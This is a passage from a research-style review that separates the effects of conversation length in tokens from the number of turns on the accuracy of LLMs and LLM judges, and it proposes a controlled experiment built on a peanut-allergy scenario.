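The turn count here must also include the agent's tool steps, because trajectories in the single-turn planning tasks average 7.1 turns in the easy set and 13.5 in the hard one, even though the user makes only one request. A 31-turn trajectory may therefore contain only a few user messages.

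The tasks change with the number of turns, much as they do with length in Long-RewardBench. Trajectories in the tool-irrelevance set have at least two turns and average 2.2, so more than 90% of them must fall in the bin for one to five turns. The 12 judges in the main results average 61% accuracy on that set, compared with 78% on easy single-turn planning, where the median is seven turns. The low accuracy at one to five turns therefore probably reflects the type of task.

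The table is also hard to reconcile with the main results. Most trajectories of 6 to 15 turns come from error recovery and three of the planning sets, where the judges average 67% to 78% and the scalar models 65% to 70%. For that bin, the table gives only 62.5% for the judges and 58.0% for the scalar models. It may cover different evaluators, or the pairs in that bin may be harder than others in the same sets. Wang and colleagues don't say which evaluators the averages include or how many pairs each bin contains. The last row may also contain an error. In the other four rows, the combined figure for all evaluators is midway between the figures for the two types, but in the last row it is 57.5%, while the midpoint is 58.9%.

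These figures are therefore weak evidence, but they don't suggest that a large number of turns by itself makes prompted judges less accurate. Better-controlled experiments exist for models that answer questions instead of judging replies.

### Adding text without adding turns

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models the facts needed to solve a problem, then thousands of irrelevant tokens, then the question. This is like a user mentioning a peanut allergy, pasting in an unrelated essay and asking for a dinner recipe, all in one message.

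In a separate test, the models had to repeat the facts and the question word for word, to check that they could still find them. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them still fell by 24.2%.

The irrelevant essays could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost accuracy on all four kinds of task. Du and colleagues then blocked the models from attending to the filler, which left only a larger gap in position between the facts and the question. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 20 to 50 points and Mistral lost 8 to 34, depending on the task.

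Distance can't fully explain the loss either. Even when the spaces came before the facts, keeping the facts next to the question, Llama lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work on how training favours some positions in the text over others.

Larger commercial models of the time did better. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and nothing on a simple addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained six to nine points on school mathematics but lost up to 11 on programming. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions, but its results may contain a mistake, since the paper lists the same four numbers for two of the model's other tasks.

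So tokens can lower accuracy when the number of turns stays the same, at least in small models. Du and colleagues also had Mistral write out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from those facts alone, which raised its accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. This suggests a remedy for judges, which could quote the relevant messages and compare the replies using only those quotes. The remedy works only if the judge finds the right messages, and a reply's connection to a peanut allergy is harder to spot than the facts in a mathematics problem.

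### Cutting the same text into more turns

In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change by giving each model the same play-by-play record of a basketball or hockey game in 1, 10 or 20 turns. They then asked for statistics about part of the game. (CompliBench is by a different Yang and colleagues.)

Of the 19 models, 18 scored lower with 20 turns than with one, and the median loss was about nine points. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained four. Most of the loss came from the first split, from one turn to 10, which lowered scores by a median of 6.8 points. Going from 10 turns to 20 lowered them by a median of 1.5 points, and eight models improved. If each additional turn lowered scores by a similar amount, the second step would have reduced them about as much as the first.

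The extra turns may also add text, because in the benchmark's usual dialogues the user asks for the current score in each turn and the model answers. Another experiment helps separate the effect of this text from the effect of the turns. Yang and colleagues compared a 20-turn dialogue with the same dialogue joined into one long message, which appears to keep the earlier questions and answers. The table shows scores for six of the models.

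| Model | Record in one turn | 20 turns joined into one message | 20 separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 42.2 | 30.3 |
| o1 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.4 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 34.8 | 33.1 |

Across all 19 models, separate turns scored a median of only 1.7 points below the joined version, and six models did better with separate turns. The joined version scored a median of 6.8 points below the record in one turn. If the two experiments used comparable questions, as their similar 20-turn scores suggest, most of the loss came from the additional questions and answers, not from the boundaries between turns. The model o1 is a clear exception, since it lost 18 points only when the turns were separate.

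Yang and colleagues suggest that the markers between messages draw attention away from the content. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention to the key information fell from 0.000714 with one turn to 0.000274 with 20 turns. This is an example from one small model, and the added questions and answers could also have drawn attention away.

More turns can also help. When the models had to report the score after each part of the record, 17 of the 19 did better with 20 turns than with one. GPT-4o rose from 5.0% to 76.6%, presumably because each turn gave it less to add up. A judge might also benefit from assessing a conversation turn by turn and keeping notes. But two versions of o3-mini did worse with 20 turns because their early errors carried forward, and errors in a judge's notes could carry forward too.

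### Information that arrives in pieces

MARS-Bench provides all its records at the start in the one-turn version and provides them in order across turns in the others. In many real conversations, users also leave out information the chatbot needs and supply it later.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions from benchmarks into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over several turns.

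Laban and Hayashi found that fifteen models performed 39% worse on average when the information came in pieces over more than one turn. Their introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop. The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, so it did not require many turns or many tokens. The models guessed at missing details, proposed a final answer too early and then relied on it after the user had supplied more information. Laban and Hayashi also tested a version with all the pieces listed in a single message, to separate the effect of rewording the problem from the effect of revealing it gradually.

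If models' early answers cause the loss, removing them should help. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on 48 of the split mathematics problems. The models saw every user message in both conditions, but saw their own earlier replies in only one.

| Model | With its own replies | Without its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
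| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The gain for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two gains are unlikely to be. Removing the replies also shortens the input, so the test doesn't show that the replies' content alone caused the loss. But these conversations had only four to nine pieces of information and were far shorter than the inputs Du and colleagues used.

### Mistakes and changes in the history

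If earlier mistakes matter, a history without them should do less harm. The spoken conversations in *Audio MultiChallenge* have three to eight turns, and every model receives the same history, with errors in the assistant's replies removed. Scores showed no meaningful relationship with the number of turns. On some tasks, the correct earlier replies may have helped by showing the model how to follow the user's instructions.

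In the same data, models stayed consistent with their earlier statements in 33.3% of conversations with up to a minute of user speech, but in only 20.0% of those with three to five minutes. This drop fits a token-based explanation better than a turn-based one. However, the conversations cover a narrow range of turn counts, and longer recordings may contain harder problems.

A correct conversation history can be better than no history. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models medical, financial and legal questions at the end of conversations with two to five turns. For 100 finance questions, they replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies with answers that people had written and checked against evidence. The model then answered the final question more accurately than it did with its own replies in the history or when given the question alone.

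They also varied how many tokens of history the model could read. Factual accuracy fell only slightly as the history grew, and the rate of false statements showed no clear trend. The main effect was wordier answers.

One experiment tested the effect of mistakes directly by changing only the turn before each of 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone. Correct but irrelevant information lowered factual accuracy a little, an irrelevant error lowered it more, and an error related to the question lowered it the most. The number of turns and the final question stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the history affects accuracy.

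An earlier answer that was correct when the chatbot gave it can also mislead, for example if the user has since changed a plan and the answer no longer applies. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When History Helps and Hurts* with pairs of conversations, on 13 models that process images, video or audio. In one type of pair, the user asks a question about one clip and later asks the same question about another. Both conversations have the same second clip, correct final answer and number of turns. Only the first clip differs, so that its answer matches the correct final answer in one conversation and conflicts with it in the other.

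In conversations with five turns, median accuracy was 79.5% when the answers matched and 48.5% when they conflicted. In the other type of pair, the user asks about an earlier clip after showing a new one. Median accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.9% when the new clip suggested a plausible wrong answer. The strongest models lost less accuracy. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, for example, fell from 93.8% to 74.6% on these pairs. Sun and colleagues also found lower accuracy with five turns than with two, but they point out that the two sets of conversations also differ in content.

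The largest losses come from the second experiment in Şenol's paper. In conversations of 100 turns, the user kept reporting changes to a budget, a set of warehouses, a laboratory protocol or a project schedule, and in every turn asked a question with an exact answer. The accuracy of three models fell from about 60% at the start to about 10% after 20 turns.

Harder questions can't explain the loss. When the questions stayed easy throughout a conversation, accuracy from turn 21 to turn 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history, but 82% to 86% when the model instead received the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

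However, the summary changed several things at once. It cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, removed the model's earlier mistakes and applied every update for the model. Şenol says the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The experiment also used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and even its hardest questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B.

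### Why judges may behave differently

A judge receives the whole finished conversation at once, and none of the replies are its own. It therefore can't propose an answer before the user has supplied the facts and then keep relying on that answer in later turns. Much of the loss that Laban and Hayashi found may not carry over to judging.

The chatbot's mistakes are still in the text, though, and a judge may accept them. If the chatbot wrongly says in its third reply that satay sauce contains no peanuts, a judge that accepts this will approve the recipe. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% in Şenol's long conversations, its replies to the same message became slightly more alike, and their reasoning became only a little less coherent. A judge that uses coherence to assess quality could miss most of that failure.

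Findings about changes of plan probably apply more directly to judges. Weak judges on Plan-RewardBench preferred agents that carried out a user's original request after the user had changed it, much as models in Sun and colleagues' test gave outdated answers.

The effect of turn boundaries may depend on the type of evaluator. Developers usually give a prompted judge the conversation as a transcript inside one message, much like the joined version in MARS-Bench. Scalar reward models usually receive conversations in a chat format, with markers between messages. If those markers reduce accuracy, they should reduce it more for scalar models. Scalar models' low accuracy beyond 30 turns on Plan-RewardBench fits this, but short context windows would explain it just as well.

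Du and colleagues' results on filler require the fewest assumptions when applied to judges, because a judge also has to use facts from a long text it didn't write. But choosing between two replies is different from solving a problem. A scalar model that misreads the history might lower both replies' scores equally and still choose correctly. A judge that writes out its reasoning might lose more accuracy, because it can make an early mistake in its analysis and build on it.

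### An experiment that would separate tokens from turns

Settling the question for judges requires changing tokens and turns independently while keeping the flaw the same. The simplest version has four kinds of conversation:

| | 10 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 800 tokens per turn | 200 tokens per turn |
| 32,000 tokens | 3,200 tokens per turn | 800 tokens per turn |

Sorting real conversations by length mostly compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, where tokens and turns have grown together. The other two cells make it possible to calculate each effect separately:

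loss from tokens = accuracy at 8,000 tokens − accuracy at 32,000 tokens, with turns fixed

loss from turns = accuracy at 10 turns − accuracy at 40 turns, with tokens fixed

Suppose a judge is right on 85% of pairs when conversations have few tokens and few turns, 84% with few tokens and many turns, 75% with many tokens and few turns, and 74% with many of both. More tokens then lower accuracy by ten points, and more turns lower it by one. If accuracy with many of both were 60% instead, many turns would lower accuracy substantially only in conversations that also had many tokens.

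Every conversation would end with the same five turns, totaling 4,000 tokens, which start with the allergy message and finish with the dinner request. The judge would then choose between the same two recipes, one of them with satay sauce. The conversations would differ only before the allergy message, so its distance from the request would stay fixed in both tokens and turns. In that earlier part, the user could share a collection of recipes in a few long messages or many short ones, with replies that the researchers have written and checked.

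This design fixes the distance between the allergy and the request, so the allergy's relative position would change with length. It would come halfway through the 8,000-token conversations but seven-eighths of the way through the 32,000-token ones. Because GPT-4o was worst at finding planted errors in the middle of a text, the researchers should repeat the test with the allergy halfway through every conversation. The distance to the request would then grow with length, and comparing the two versions would show how much position and distance matter.

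To test whether the content of the history matters, the researchers could write a second set of conversations with the same numbers of tokens and turns. In these, the chatbot would make a mistake about an ingredient, or the user would switch from one menu to another. Neither change should affect which recipe is right. A control set would leave out the allergy message.

The researchers would need to report unreadable verdicts separately and run pairwise judges with the responses in both orders. They would also need to test many different flaws, because a result about peanuts might not hold for a forgotten budget or deadline. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% four times out of five, they would need about 1,100 pairs per cell if each cell used different pairs. Using the same pairs in all four cells should reduce that number, because each pair is then compared with itself.

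Wang and colleagues have published their trajectories, so an easier first step would be to compare pairs from the same task family that have similar numbers of tokens but different numbers of turns. This could show whether the scalar models' accuracy still drops beyond 30 turns when token counts are similar, although the tasks and errors would vary from pair to pair.
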